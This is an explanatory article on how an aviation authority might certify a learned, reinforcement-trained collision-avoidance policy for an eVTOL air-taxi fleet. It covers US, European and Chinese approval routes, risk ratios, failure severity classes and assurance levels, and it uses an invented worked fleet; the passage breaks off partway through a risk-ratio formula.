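# Certifying Learned Collision-Avoidance Policies for eVTOL Fleets

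## What is being certified, and what certification means

An electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft, or eVTOL, takes off and lands on electrically driven rotors, so it needs no runway. Many designs shift the lift to a wing in cruise because a wing uses less energy. Most developers plan to use them as air taxis, carrying a handful of passengers on short flights over a city. If the business grows as its backers hope, dozens of these aircraft will share the low airspace over one city, and something has to keep them apart. Researchers have proposed giving part of that job to software that learned to avoid other aircraft in simulation, instead of software whose manoeuvres were written by engineers. An aviation authority has to approve such software before it can protect paying passengers.

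Certification is the aviation authority's formal finding that something meets the requirements that apply to it. A type certificate covers a design, a production certificate covers the factory that builds copies of it, an airworthiness certificate covers each aircraft, and an operating certificate covers the company that flies them. An avoidance system built into the aircraft is part of the design, so the authority examines it during type certification.

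### The industry at the end of 2026

As of 1 December 2026, no eVTOL had a type certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), a review in the trade magazine Aviation International News (AIN). Launch dates have slipped repeatedly. Uber's air taxi division first expected service in 2023. Joby Aviation, which bought the division, aimed for 2024, and manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and 2026. The industry still lacks approved designs, although the operating rules are in place. The FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* page describes the agency's updates for powered-lift aircraft, the category that includes most eVTOLs, as complete.

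Joby and Archer Aviation now expect to begin US passenger operations in 2027. According to AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026), Joby expects FAA pilots to begin training on its aircraft in the first half of that year. After training, they will fly the tests that count towards a type certificate. Joby's policy chief, Greg Bowles, says these tests usually take six to 18 months, so a mid-2027 start would mean finishing between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Archer has yet to complete a piloted transition from hover to wing-borne flight, and the experimental certificate it received in November covers only runway take-offs and landings. Such limited authorisations permit demonstrations and some early passenger flights, but both companies still need the full type certificate for routine commercial service (Ryan, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations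 to 2027*, 2026).

The FAA's eVTOL Integration Pilot Program (eIPP) pairs state and local governments with manufacturers and operators so that they can fly real missions before certification. It has eight projects across 28 states. The first missions, in July, carried a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore on electric airplanes that use a runway, not on eVTOLs.

Most of this work has used piloted aircraft. According to AIN, three manufacturers are testing autonomous flight in the programme, and only Elroy Air is using an eVTOL. Its hybrid-electric cargo aircraft made the programme's first uncrewed flights in Louisiana in August. Joby and Reliable Robotics used Cessna Caravans, which are conventional airplanes, with a safety pilot on board and another person supervising from the ground.

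### Three layers of separation

Aviation spreads the job of keeping aircraft apart over three layers, which differ mainly in how much time is left.

Strategic deconfliction happens minutes to hours before take-off. If two flight plans would put aircraft at the same crossing at the same time, one operator changes its route, altitude or departure time. This depends on aircraft keeping to their plans, and it doesn't protect against an aircraft without a filed plan.

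In flight, an aircraft must remain "well clear" of others, which means keeping enough separation, set in time and distance, that nobody needs an emergency manoeuvre. This task runs from roughly two minutes to half a minute before the aircraft would be closest. On a conventional aircraft, the pilot looks out of the window and makes an early, gentle turn. A detect and avoid (DAA) system senses the other traffic and avoids it in the pilot's place, or helps the pilot to do so.

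Collision avoidance covers the last half-minute or less before a possible collision, when the aircraft have lost well-clear separation or are about to lose it. By then comfort and the flight plan no longer matter, and the system commands whatever climb, descent or turn will prevent contact.

These times are round figures, and the exact thresholds vary between standards. Two aircraft flying head-on at 60 metres per second each close 120 metres every second, so one must detect the other at 3.6 kilometres to have thirty seconds of warning. The learned policies that researchers have trained for eVTOLs choose manoeuvres in flight, so they serve to keep aircraft well clear, to avoid collisions, or both.

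Engineers usually measure how well an avoidance system works by counting near mid-air collisions (NMACs), because actual collisions are too rare. An NMAC occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. Most NMACs would end without contact, so they are a cautious stand-in for collisions.

The usual score is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = (probability of an NMAC with the system) ÷ (probability of an NMAC without it)

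Both probabilities must come from the same set of encounters. Suppose engineers simulate 100,000 encounters (all numbers in this example are invented). With no avoidance, 2,000 of them end in an NMAC, a probability of 0.02. With the system on, 100 do, a probability of 0.001. The risk ratio is 0.001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.05, so the system removes 95% of the risk in those encounters.

Of the remaining 100, perhaps 80 are cases that the system failed to resolve, and 20 are encounters that would have ended harmlessly if the system had not ordered a manoeuvre. The risk ratio counts both kinds equally, although an authority will probably care a good deal about the 20. The ratio also leaves out how often encounters happen, so a fleet in crowded airspace can have an excellent risk ratio and still suffer more NMACs than a fleet with a mediocre ratio in nearly empty airspace.

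### EHang's pilotless aircraft as a precedent

In October 2023, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) certified EHang's EH216-S, a pilotless passenger eVTOL with two seats and 16 rotors. The aircraft also has production and airworthiness certificates, and EHang's joint venture in Hefei, Hey Airlines, has held an operating certificate since March 2025. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports an EHang executive's count of more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei. That is hard to reconcile with the figure a regional news outlet gave a month earlier, which was just over 3,000 for Hefei and Guangzhou together (大皖新闻, *科幻成真！合肥骆岗公园“空中飞的”开展商业化试运行*, 2026).

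Whatever the true number, these flights are weak evidence about avoidance, because the approval conditions keep most other traffic away. The first issue of the EH216-S's *Type Certificate Data Sheet*, from October 2023, confines the aircraft to segregated airspace, which is reserved to keep other traffic out. It also limits flights to daylight, to sparsely populated areas, to no more than 120 metres above the ground, and to places where the remote crew of at least two operators can see the aircraft. The trial flights in Hefei follow fixed sightseeing routes that begin and end at the same place, and 大皖新闻 describes the passengers as mainly invited customers and media.

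CAAC wrote a detect-and-avoid requirement for the aircraft. It appears in ICAO's *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022), an English version that China presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization. The aircraft must detect and avoid terrain and obstacles, weather beyond its limits, and other unmanned aircraft within a safety distance. Its manoeuvres must follow aviation's ordinary avoidance rules, and the remote crew must be notified of any departure from the flight plan. The requirements for onboard systems, data links and the ground station do not mention neural networks or training data, and a design with hand-written avoidance logic could satisfy them all.

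Regulators use "autonomous" in different senses. Under its special conditions, the EH216-S flies autonomously along a preselected flight plan. It must be able to continue on its own if the data link fails, but the remote crew can take manual control while the link is working. The Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department, in its definitions for small drones, reserves "autonomous operation" for flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. The EH216-S in normal operation would not meet that definition.

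The certificates have not led to ordinary commercial service either. *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026) reports that EHang still lacks approval to sell tickets to the public. The company's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, blames the delay in Hefei on caution after a serious accident in late June 2026, which involved a piloted light sport aircraft and had no direct connection with EHang. 财新网's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) describes slower approvals across the low-altitude industry since the accident, and Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* calls the stall "indefinite".

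EHang's approval shows that an authority can write requirements for a pilotless passenger aircraft and certify a design against them. An applicant with a learned avoidance policy for busy, shared airspace can follow the same procedure but can reuse little of the evidence.

### Rules, means of compliance and standards

The Chinese document is also a convenient place to see how three kinds of text fit together, since newcomers to certification often confuse them.

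A rule is binding and usually states a result. For example, the rule "detect and avoid other aircraft" doesn't specify how far away the sensor must detect them or how many tests are enough. The rules an authority sets for a particular design make up its certification basis. For the EH216-S, the certification basis is a single document, the special conditions.

A means of compliance fills that gap. It is a method the authority accepts for showing that a design meets the rule, such as a set of simulated encounters with a pass mark. The special conditions require EHang to use CAAC-approved means of compliance, which may include consensus standards.

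An industry standard is a document that engineers from manufacturers, operators and authorities agree on in a committee, under a body such as RTCA in the United States or EUROCAE in Europe. It has no legal force of its own, but once an authority accepts it as a means of compliance, an applicant who follows it knows in advance what evidence will be enough. An applicant may usually propose a different method, but then has to persuade the authority that it is good enough.

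A learned policy rarely conflicts with a rule like "detect and avoid", because such a rule does not prescribe how the software works internally. Problems tend to arise with the accepted methods for checking software, which assume that people wrote its logic.

### What a learned policy is

In this field, a policy is the rule that maps an aircraft's observations, such as the positions, speeds and headings of nearby aircraft, to the manoeuvre it flies or advises, such as a turn, a climb or a change of speed. Engineers can write a policy by hand, for example by specifying that the aircraft turns right if another is approaching head-on and will pass too close within 40 seconds. In a learned policy, a trained neural network maps the observations to manoeuvres.

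A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A small network with 25 inputs, two layers of 128 units and five outputs has 20,485 adjustable weights and constants. They jointly determine the network's behaviour, and engineers can seldom say what purpose any single one serves.

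Reinforcement learning finds those numbers by trial and error. The network flies a simulated aircraft and receives a score, the reward, after each step. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the expected total reward, and repeats this over a very large number of simulated flights. If the designers deduct 1,000 points for an NMAC and 1 point for each turn, a turn raises the expected total reward only if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than 0.001. That threshold follows from the two penalties, not from a written requirement, and the trained network may only approximate it. When several aircraft learn together in one simulation, the method is called multi-agent reinforcement learning.

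### An invented fleet

The later steps use one example, in which every number is invented. An operator wants to fly 60 air taxis over one city for 200,000 flight hours a year in total. That is about nine hours a day for each aircraft and, if the service runs 16 hours a day, an average of 34 in the air at once. All 60 carry the same learned policy, with the same weights, so a flaw in the policy is present in the whole fleet from the first day, and two aircraft that meet may both have it. The policy considers up to four nearby aircraft at a time, so a fifth has no influence on the manoeuvre.

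Certification is difficult for the operator because it requires engineers to specify behaviour and then check the product against the specification. For conventional software, they break the intended function into detailed requirements, write code for each, and test the code against its requirement. A reviewer can trace any line of code back to a requirement. The taxi policy also has a statement of intent (stay apart, follow the rules of the air), but its weights come from a training run and were not derived from detailed requirements.

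Testing alone cannot make up for this. A policy might take five numbers describing its own aircraft and five for each of four neighbours, 25 in all. If each number could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁵ possible situations, and a computer checking a million per second would need about 300 billion years to check them all. Conventional software can have just as many possible inputs, but its code sorts them into a manageable number of branches, each with a stated purpose. Engineers can test those branches one by one, whereas a network has no comparable list of cases to test.

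Once training stops and the weights are fixed, a network of this kind can be as repeatable as any other calculation. If one of the 60 taxis turns left towards a third aircraft, an engineer can replay the encounter and get the same left turn every time. The objection is that the engineer lacks a requirement against which to judge the turn, not that the network is unpredictable in the everyday sense.

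## Finding which approvals apply to the aircraft and its avoidance system

The operator of the hypothetical fleet of 60 air taxis has to decide what the policy may do and where it runs before applying for any approvals. A policy that recommends a turn to a pilot in the cockpit needs different approvals from one that flies the turn itself, even if both have the same weights.

### How much authority the policy has

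The most cautious design keeps a pilot on board and limits the policy to advice. The authority can then count the pilot as a check on the policy, but only if the pilot has time to assess the advice. Advice on staying well clear may come a minute before closest approach, which is long enough for the pilot to see the other aircraft and disagree. A collision-avoidance advisory may come only 20 seconds before. Airlines train pilots to follow these advisories at once because a delayed manoeuvre may not work. The pilot therefore offers little protection against a wrong advisory.

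A remote pilot has no window to look out of. If the sensors miss a light aircraft and the screen doesn't show it, the pilot has no reason to question the screen. Moving the pilot to the ground therefore demands more of the sensors and the policy, even though a human still makes the decision.

A policy that manoeuvres by itself may still involve a pilot. *Automated Collision Avoidance (ACA) and Automated Return to Course (ARTC)* (Scheff, 2018), a review for NASA of existing requirements, uses an RTCA committee's definition, under which avoidance is automated when the aircraft reacts to an advisory from its collision-avoidance system without input from the pilot in command. Scheff divides the function into six steps. The system receives the advisory, warns the remote pilot, allows time to intervene "if appropriate", sends commands to the flight controls, lets the pilot monitor the manoeuvre,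 and reports its completion.

Four of those six steps involve the remote pilot. With an average of 34 taxis in the air, the operator would need 34 remote pilots on duty, or fewer who each watch several aircraft and may not notice a warning in time. An applicant who claims human intervention as a safeguard would have to show that it works in the seconds available. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades machine-learning applications by a similar division of authority between human and machine.

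### On board or on the ground

The type design, the complete aircraft description that the authority approves, includes the weights of an onboard policy. Retraining the policy changes the design, so the applicant needs approval before an aircraft with the new weights carries passengers.

A ground-based policy could run in the operator's control station or at a company that sells traffic services. For uncrewed aircraft, the FAA has treated the control station and radio link as "associated elements". The type certificate covers the aircraft alone, and the operating limitations set minimum specifications for those elements. China covered EHang's ground station in the same special conditions as the aircraft. An outside traffic service would need its own approval.

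A passenger operator who runs the policy on the ground will probably need more approvals than one who runs it on board. The link to the ground can fail, so the aircraft still needs some onboard means of avoiding traffic, and the applicant has to certify that too. The link also adds delay. If a message to the ground and back took two seconds (an invented figure), two taxis closing at 120 metres per second would come 240 metres nearer in that time. The advantages of a ground computer are that it can hold the positions and plans of every taxi, and that it can be heavier and draw more power than anything on board.

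### The special-class route in the United States

Part 21 of the US aviation regulations (Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 14 CFR) covers certification. The FAA has ready-made airworthiness standards for airplanes and helicopters, but none for powered-lift aircraft, which take off like a helicopter and cruise on a wing. It therefore treats them as a "special class" under Section 21.17(b). For each design, the FAA applies the appropriate parts of the existing standards and adds criteria that provide an equivalent level of safety.

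At first the FAA did this one aircraft at a time, publishing each set of proposed criteria for public comment. In July 2025 it issued an advisory circular, *Type Certification—Powered-lift*, with a standard set of criteria for battery-electric aircraft that weigh up to 12,500 pounds and carry up to six passengers. The circular is nonbinding guidance, but an applicant whose design needs only the standard criteria can skip publication and comment.

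Suppose the invented taxi weighs 5,000 pounds and seats four passengers. It is within the size limits, and with a pilot on board, much of the standard set of criteria should fit. Without a pilot, several criteria no longer make sense as written. One requires that pilots of average skill be able to carry out the take-off and landing procedures consistently. Another requires that the design allow the pilot to choose the direction and area of touchdown after a loss of power. The criteria also include detailed requirements for cockpit voice recorders. An applicant for a pilotless version would have to propose replacements.

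A learned policy could trigger the same process even on a piloted aircraft. If a design has a "unique, novel, or unusual" feature that the standard criteria do not adequately address, the FAA can require additional criteria, which it must then publish for comment. The FAA would write a "special condition" for such a feature on an ordinary airplane, but for special-class aircraft it adds the new criterion directly to the certification basis instead. The Chinese and European documents with "special condition" in their titles are different because each sets out requirements for a whole aircraft.

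The criteria do not prescribe a particular method. For engine-control software, for instance, the applicant must use a structured development process whose rigour matches the hazard and a verification method acceptable to the FAA.

Some criteria bear on avoidance without mentioning it. Applicants can choose "essential" or "increased" performance. After a critical loss of thrust during take-off, an essential-performance aircraft must be able to stop or land safely, while an increased-performance aircraft that has passed its decision point must be able to continue the take-off. At 1,000 feet above the take-off surface, the increased-performance aircraft must still climb at a gradient of at least 1.7%. At a forward speed of 60 metres per second, that is a climb of about one metre per second, which would gain 31 metres, or roughly 100 feet, in thirty seconds. That only equals the vertical limit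 for an NMAC. A real aircraft would probably fly more slowly in its take-off configuration and gain less. If a policy learned to escape by climbing in a simulator where every rotor always worked, it could command a climb that the aircraft can't achieve after losing thrust.

Flight testing will expose few such errors. The FAA's baseline is at least 300 flight hours to test whether a powered-lift aircraft functions reliably, and the applicant may replace some of those hours with bench tests by agreement. The hypothetical fleet would fly that much in little more than half a day. Three hundred hours of testing can show that the sensors, computers and controls work together, but the aircraft will have few dangerous encounters unless the test team stages them.

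### Issue papers and equipment approval

The applicant and the FAA work out the difficult points in issue papers. Each one sets out a single problem, the agency's position, the applicant's position and, once they agree, the conclusion. One paper usually records the certification basis, and others record means of compliance that no published guidance covers. For a learned policy, an early paper might address which evidence can replace tracing code to requirements. Issue papers are normally confidential to the project, so a second applicant can't look up what the first one agreed to. In Europe, EASA uses certification review items for much the same purpose.

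Avoidance equipment can also have its own approval, separate from the aircraft's. A technical standard order (TSO) is an FAA minimum performance standard for one type of equipment. The FAA authorises a manufacturer that meets the standard to make the equipment and mark it as compliant. For example, TSO-C211 covers detect-and-avoid systems, and TSO-C119 the collision-avoidance equipment in airliners. EASA's equivalents are European technical standard orders (ETSOs).

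An authorisation does not include permission to install the equipment. The installer must show that it works in the particular aircraft, with its antennas, displays and controls, either during the original type certification or through a supplemental type certificate, which approves a later modification.

A TSO suits a company that wants to sell one avoidance unit to many aircraft manufacturers. It fits a learned policy less well because its standards describe particular functions and usually call for conventional software assurance. The company may ask to deviate from a TSO if it can show equivalent safety. It can also have the policy approved without a TSO, as part of one aircraft's type design, but the approval then covers only that aircraft model. This limit matters little for a policy trained on one aircraft's climb and turn performance, because the evidence would have been hard to transfer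 anyway.

### See and avoid, and the operating rules

Flights must also follow the operating rules. The central one for avoidance is 14 CFR 91.113, which requires each person operating an aircraft to keep watch, whenever the weather allows, so as to see and avoid other aircraft. This applies under both visual and instrument flight rules, so a pilot can't leave the job entirely to air traffic control.

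The same section sets out which aircraft gives way. Two aircraft approaching head-on each turn right. When two aircraft of the same category converge, the one on the other's right has priority, and an overtaking aircraft passes on the right. These rules supply a part of the specification that training does not. Engineers can use them to judge an air taxi's left turn in a head-on encounter, even if its policy has an excellent risk ratio.

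However, they are an incomplete specification. The aircraft that gives way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other unless it is "well clear", and the section doesn't define that as a distance. It also ranks aircraft only in pairs. If three air taxis converge on one point from directions 120 degrees apart, each must give way to the one on its right, so none has priority over both of the others.

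If a pilot is on board, the pilot keeps watch and the policy assists. If nobody on board can look out, the operator cannot comply with "see" in the ordinary sense. The operator then needs a waiver, an exemption or a new rule, and has to show that its detect-and-avoid system is an acceptable substitute. The FAA may waive Section 91.113 if it finds that the operation can be conducted safely.

Air taxi companies also need an operating certificate under Part 135, which governs on-demand passenger flights. Part 194 adapts the operating rules to powered-lift, and the FAA's *Powered-Lift Operations* (2024) explains how operators comply with specific provisions. Part 194 covers pilot certification and training at length, and an applicant without a pilot on board would need relief from provisions written for aircraft that have one. The updates that the FAA describes as complete are therefore most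 useful for piloted aircraft.

### Why Part 108 doesn't cover passenger eVTOLs

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, is the most important pending US rule for uncrewed aircraft. It would replace case-by-case waivers for drones that fly beyond visual line of sight (farther than the operator can see). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the final version was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. The statutory deadline is 7 December. An executive order had set an earlier one in April.

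The law firm DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) states that drones may not carry people under the proposed Part 108. That ban alone excludes the taxi, which would also exceed the proposed weight limit of 1,320 pounds and, at 60 metres per second (117 knots), the proposed speed limit of 87 knots. Part 108 flights would generally stay below 400 feet. The uses listed in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* include package delivery, agriculture, surveying and public safety.

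The proposed approvals are also much less demanding than those for a passenger aircraft. Instead of obtaining a type certificate, a manufacturer would declare that its drone meets industry standards accepted by the FAA. Neither the person responsible for the operation nor the coordinator overseeing the flights would need a pilot certificate. An operator could fly up to 100 delivery drones of at most 55 pounds under a permit, though not over the most densely populated areas. Larger fleets or heavier aircraft would require an operating certificate and closer supervision.

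A developer could first try a learned policy on small delivery drones to gain operating data and some experience of dealing with the authority. The approval would not transfer to an air taxi, and much of the data might not either, since the drones fly lower and slower and have nobody on board.

Part 108 would still affect taxis, because they may meet these drones near the ground. According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a January notice, a drone would presumptively have the right of way over a crewed aircraft. However, it would have to yield if the crewed aircraft was broadcasting its position electronically, or was taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport. It would also have to yield to any crewed aircraft in the controlled airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas, and in both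 places it would have to detect aircraft that do not broadcast.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed the right-of-way proposal. Critics found it confusing that priority would change from place to place, and many doubted that crewed aircraft could yield to drones in practice. The FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks to ask about devices that broadcast an aircraft's position, so the final rule may differ on right-of-way.

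A piloted taxi that broadcasts its position would have priority under the proposal. Whether a pilotless taxi would is less clear. US rules define an unmanned aircraft as one that nobody on board can control, so a taxi full of passengers could legally be unmanned, and the exceptions in the notice refer to "manned aircraft". Whoever trains the policy needs to know which aircraft will give way, and the proposal may not specify this when one of them is a pilotless taxi.

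### The European route

In Europe, certification starts from the Special Condition for VTOL (SC-VTOL), which EASA wrote for these aircraft, published in 2019 and revised in 2024. It applies to aircraft with up to nine passenger seats and a maximum take-off mass of 5,700 kilograms or less, and divides them into Basic and Enhanced categories. After a critical failure, a Basic aircraft must be capable of a controlled emergency landing, while an Enhanced aircraft must be able to continue to its destination or another suitable landing site.

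EASA requires the Enhanced category for commercial passenger flights and for flights over congested areas, so a city air taxi must be certified in that category. It also has the strictest limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure. The FAA makes a similar distinction between its essential and increased performance levels, but the applicant chooses the level and accepts the operating limitations that come with it.

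EU operating rules adopted in 2024 cover passenger services with piloted VTOL aircraft. Uncrewed VTOL aircraft come under Regulation 2019/947, which sorts drone operations by risk into open, specific and certified categories. Carrying people puts a flight in the certified category, where the aircraft and the operator need certificates and the remote pilot, if there is one, needs a licence. The regulation refers operators in this category to operating rules written for crewed aviation, which leave a pilot in command responsible for avoiding collisions. An applicant for a pilotless taxi would have to agree with EASA how to meet that responsibility, and how to extend SC-VTOL to the data link, the ground station and the avoidance function.

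### What the FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026

A manufacturer that wants to sell in both the United States and Europe normally certifies its aircraft with one authority and asks the other to validate the result. Differences between the two sets of requirements slow this process. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agencies agreed in June to align and simplify their approval processes for advanced aviation technologies and to integrate automated flight-deck technologies faster. They also plan to use more operational data in rulemaking. The heads of both agencies will review progress regularly, and their next conference is in Cologne in June 2027.

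These commitments to work together have not changed what an applicant must show for a learned policy. Progress on helicopters suggests that alignment can take many years. The two authorities have had a bilateral agreement since 2008, yet AIN's *EASA Strives to Simplify Rotary-wing Rule-making* (2026) reports that the number of discrepancies slowly grew. A joint group is now working to align the helicopter rules and eliminate "safety emphasis items", the subjects that a validating authority examines for itself. A second authority would probably want to examine a learned avoidance policy closely, whatever the first had concluded, because such policies are new.

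### The approvals for each design

The table applies to a winged, battery-electric passenger taxi flying commercially over a city. "Pilotless" means nobody flies the aircraft in real time, although a remote crew may supervise it.

| | Piloted: policy advises the pilot | Remotely piloted: policy directs the remote pilot | Pilotless: policy manoeuvres by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US design approval** | Type certificate under 21.17(b), mostly on the standard criteria, with an issue paper or added criterion for the policy | Type certificate under 21.17(b), with new criteria wherever the standard ones assume a pilot on board | As for remotely piloted, plus criteria for avoidance without a human decision |
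| **European design approval** | Type certificate under SC-VTOL, Enhanced category | Type certificate, with requirements added for the link, ground station and detect and avoid | As for remotely piloted, plus requirements for avoidance without a human decision |
| **Avoidance equipment** | TSO or ETSO authorisation plus installation approval, or approval within the type design | The same options, but the equipment must replace the pilot's eyes | Approval within the type design is the likelier route |
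| **US see-and-avoid duty (91.113)** | The pilot keeps watch, with the policy as an aid | Waiver, exemption or new rule | Waiver, exemption or new rule |
| **US operating approval** | Part 135 certificate, with Part 194 | Part 135 certificate, plus relief from rules that assume a pilot on board | Part 135 certificate, plus relief from rules that assume any pilot |
| **European operating approval** | Operator certificate under the 2024 rules for piloted VTOL | Certified category: certified operator and licensed remote pilot | Certified category: certified operator, and a licence for any remote pilot |
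| **If the policy runs on the ground** | Approval of the ground service and link | Approval or specification of the control station and link, or approval of an outside service | The same, plus an onboard fallback for loss of the link |
| **Proposed Part 108** | Not available | Not available, because it excludes carrying people | Not available, for the same reason |

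## Setting the safety target and the assurance level

After identifying the approvals the air taxi needs, the applicant must work out how safe the avoidance function has to be. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the ways the function could go wrong, without yet considering the causes, and grade each one by its effect on people in the aircraft and on the ground. The grade determines how rare the event must be and how rigorously they must develop the function.

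Two standards from SAE International describe this work. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761 covers safety assessment methods. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA* (2024), which combines SC-VTOL with the agency's means of compliance, refers applicants to both.

### Severity classes and the 10⁻⁹ figure

EASA calls each unwanted outcome a "failure condition". These are the limits for the Enhanced category, to which a city air taxi belongs:

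| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level (DAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, possibly a serious injury to a passenger, but no expected death | 10⁻⁷ | B |
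| Catastrophic | One or more deaths, or an aircraft that cannot continue to a safe landing | 10⁻⁹ | A |

In this category, a condition is catastrophic if it causes even one death, including that of someone on the ground. EASA justifies this by the large number of flights it expects and by public expectations of air taxis. For a Basic aircraft with two to six passenger seats, the limit for catastrophic conditions is looser, at 10⁻⁸ with level B.

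According to The Air Current, the FAA's draft policy also had stricter requirements for powered-lift aircraft carrying passengers for hire, but the final version has four levels that depend only on seats and weight. A small air taxi might therefore face a stricter target in Europe than in the United States.

The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from the rules for large airliners. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that an airliner might have about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them. The limit therefore applies to each condition separately, not to the aircraft's total accident rate.

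The invented fleet flies 200,000 hours a year, so a condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would occur about once in 5,000 years. But the manufacturer might sell far more than 60 taxis. If it sold 5,000 and each flew 3,300 hours a year for 20 years (also invented figures), the type would accumulate 330 million hours, and the expected number of occurrences would be 0.33 at 10⁻⁹ and 33 at 10⁻⁷.

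### Classifying the failures of the avoidance function

In a pilotless taxi with no other means of avoidance, an undetected loss of the collision-avoidance function is catastrophic, because the policy orders no manoeuvre when another aircraft is on a collision course. A loss that the system detects and reports is less serious, because the operator can stop launching flights and land the taxis already in the air. The applicant might argue that a detected loss is major, or hazardous in dense traffic.

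With a pilot on board, even an unreported loss might fall into a less severe class. EASA lets applicants take credit for a crew's corrective action if the crew has enough time and needs no exceptional skill or strength.

A wrong manoeuvre, such as a descent towards an aircraft below, is catastrophic if the policy flies it without a human decision. If the policy only advises the pilot, a bad well-clear advisory might be classed as less severe than a bad collision-avoidance advisory, which the pilot has no time to question.

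A needless manoeuvre in empty sky is minor, or major if it is violent enough to injure someone. In traffic, it can put the taxi on a collision course with an aircraft that would have passed safely, which makes it catastrophic. The policy has many more chances to make this error than to mishandle a real conflict, because taxis pass other aircraft harmlessly far more often than they come into conflict. Suppose the policy makes one needless manoeuvre every 100 flight hours and one in 100,000 of those ends in a collision (both figures are invented). That is 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic condition. Engineers who test the policy only on encounters that start as conflicts will miss this risk.

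The same error can also occur on many taxis at once. This is also catastrophic, which is the highest class on the scale, so five collisions in one afternoon get the same grade as one. The hazard assessment should still list simultaneous errors separately, because they undermine any argument that another taxi will correct the error.

Each applicant has to agree its own classification with the authority. ED-300A (EUROCAE, 2026) provides an example to follow, an aircraft-level hazard assessment of a generic VTOL aircraft.

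The pilotless taxi has at least one catastrophic failure condition, so its avoidance function needs level A. Unless EASA and the applicant have agreed on another allocation, EASA gives every contributing item the same level as the function. The software that runs the policy would then also need level A, unless the applicant can justify a lower level by adding an independent monitor.

There is little guidance on how to set the assurance level specifically for a learned component. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists evidence an applicant could collect, but leaves open how to determine the component's criticality and how much evidence each level of criticality requires. This NASA report concentrates on networks trained from labelled examples and does not consider reinforcement learning.

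### Equipment failures and bad choices

Suppose an air taxi meets another head-on, turns left and hits it. A sensor may have failed, or a memory chip may have corrupted one of the policy's weights. It is also possible that all the hardware worked and the policy, run correctly with its approved weights, output a left turn.

The first cause is a failure, which EASA defines as an occurrence after which a component can no longer function as intended. Engineers can use tests and service records to estimate how often parts fail, then combine the rates. If a computer fails on average once in 100,000 hours, its failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour.

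Bad weights are caused by an error, which EASA defines as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, or by crew or maintenance staff. Errors may cause failures, but EASA doesn't count them as failures. A design error is present from the first flight and has an effect whenever a situation triggers it. How often that happens depends on the traffic, so a policy that performs well over one city may perform badly over another, even on the same aircraft.

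A learned policy's bad choices are therefore different from equipment failures, and more reliable computers will not make them rarer. Some may not be errors. If the other aircraft swerves at the last second, perhaps no policy could have avoided that aircraft. An engineer can't always tell such a case from an error without a detailed requirement to judge the manoeuvre against.

The DAL deals with errors by setting the level of rigour for the development process, including how the engineers write and check requirements, how they test, and how independent the reviewers are. Authorities use it instead of an error rate because nobody can test complex software exhaustively or derive a credible failure rate from its design. The table pairs level A with 10⁻⁹ because both are responses to a catastrophic outcome, which does not mean that level A software fails once in a billion hours.

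EASA warns applicants that a development error in a level A item can make all the affected equipment fail at the same time, and it has seen this happen.

Even if a simulation could show that the policy causes fewer than 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour, the software would not meet level A, because the applicant would not have carried out the development tasks that level A requires. An applicant needs separate evidence of the equipment's failure rates, the software's development process, and the policy's risk ratio, which measures the quality of its choices.

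### Deriving the required risk ratio

*NAS-wide Encounter Rate Evaluation using Historical Radar Data*, a NASA analysis of US airspace, derives the required risk ratio from the encounter rate, the risk of collision without avoidance and the desired level of safety. It defines the risk ratio using mid-air collisions instead of NMACs. The example below assumes that the system reduces both by the same factor. An applicant would have to check this, since the remaining NMACs might have smaller or larger miss distances than the ones the system prevented.

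We assume that, after strategic deconfliction, an air taxi without collision avoidance would have one NMAC per 10,000 flight hours, and that one NMAC in ten is a collision. Both figures are invented.

collisions without avoidance = 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per flight hour

required risk ratio = target ÷ 10⁻⁵

A target of 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour requires a risk ratio of 10⁻⁴, meaning the system may fail to prevent only one in 10,000 potential collisions. A target of 10⁻⁷ requires a ratio of 10⁻², or one in 100. Published detect-and-avoid standards allow risk ratios much higher than 10⁻⁴.

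This assumes that the equipment always works. If q is the probability that it is out of action when a conflict arises, and r is the risk ratio when it works, then:

collision rate = 10⁻⁵ × (q + (1 − q) × r)

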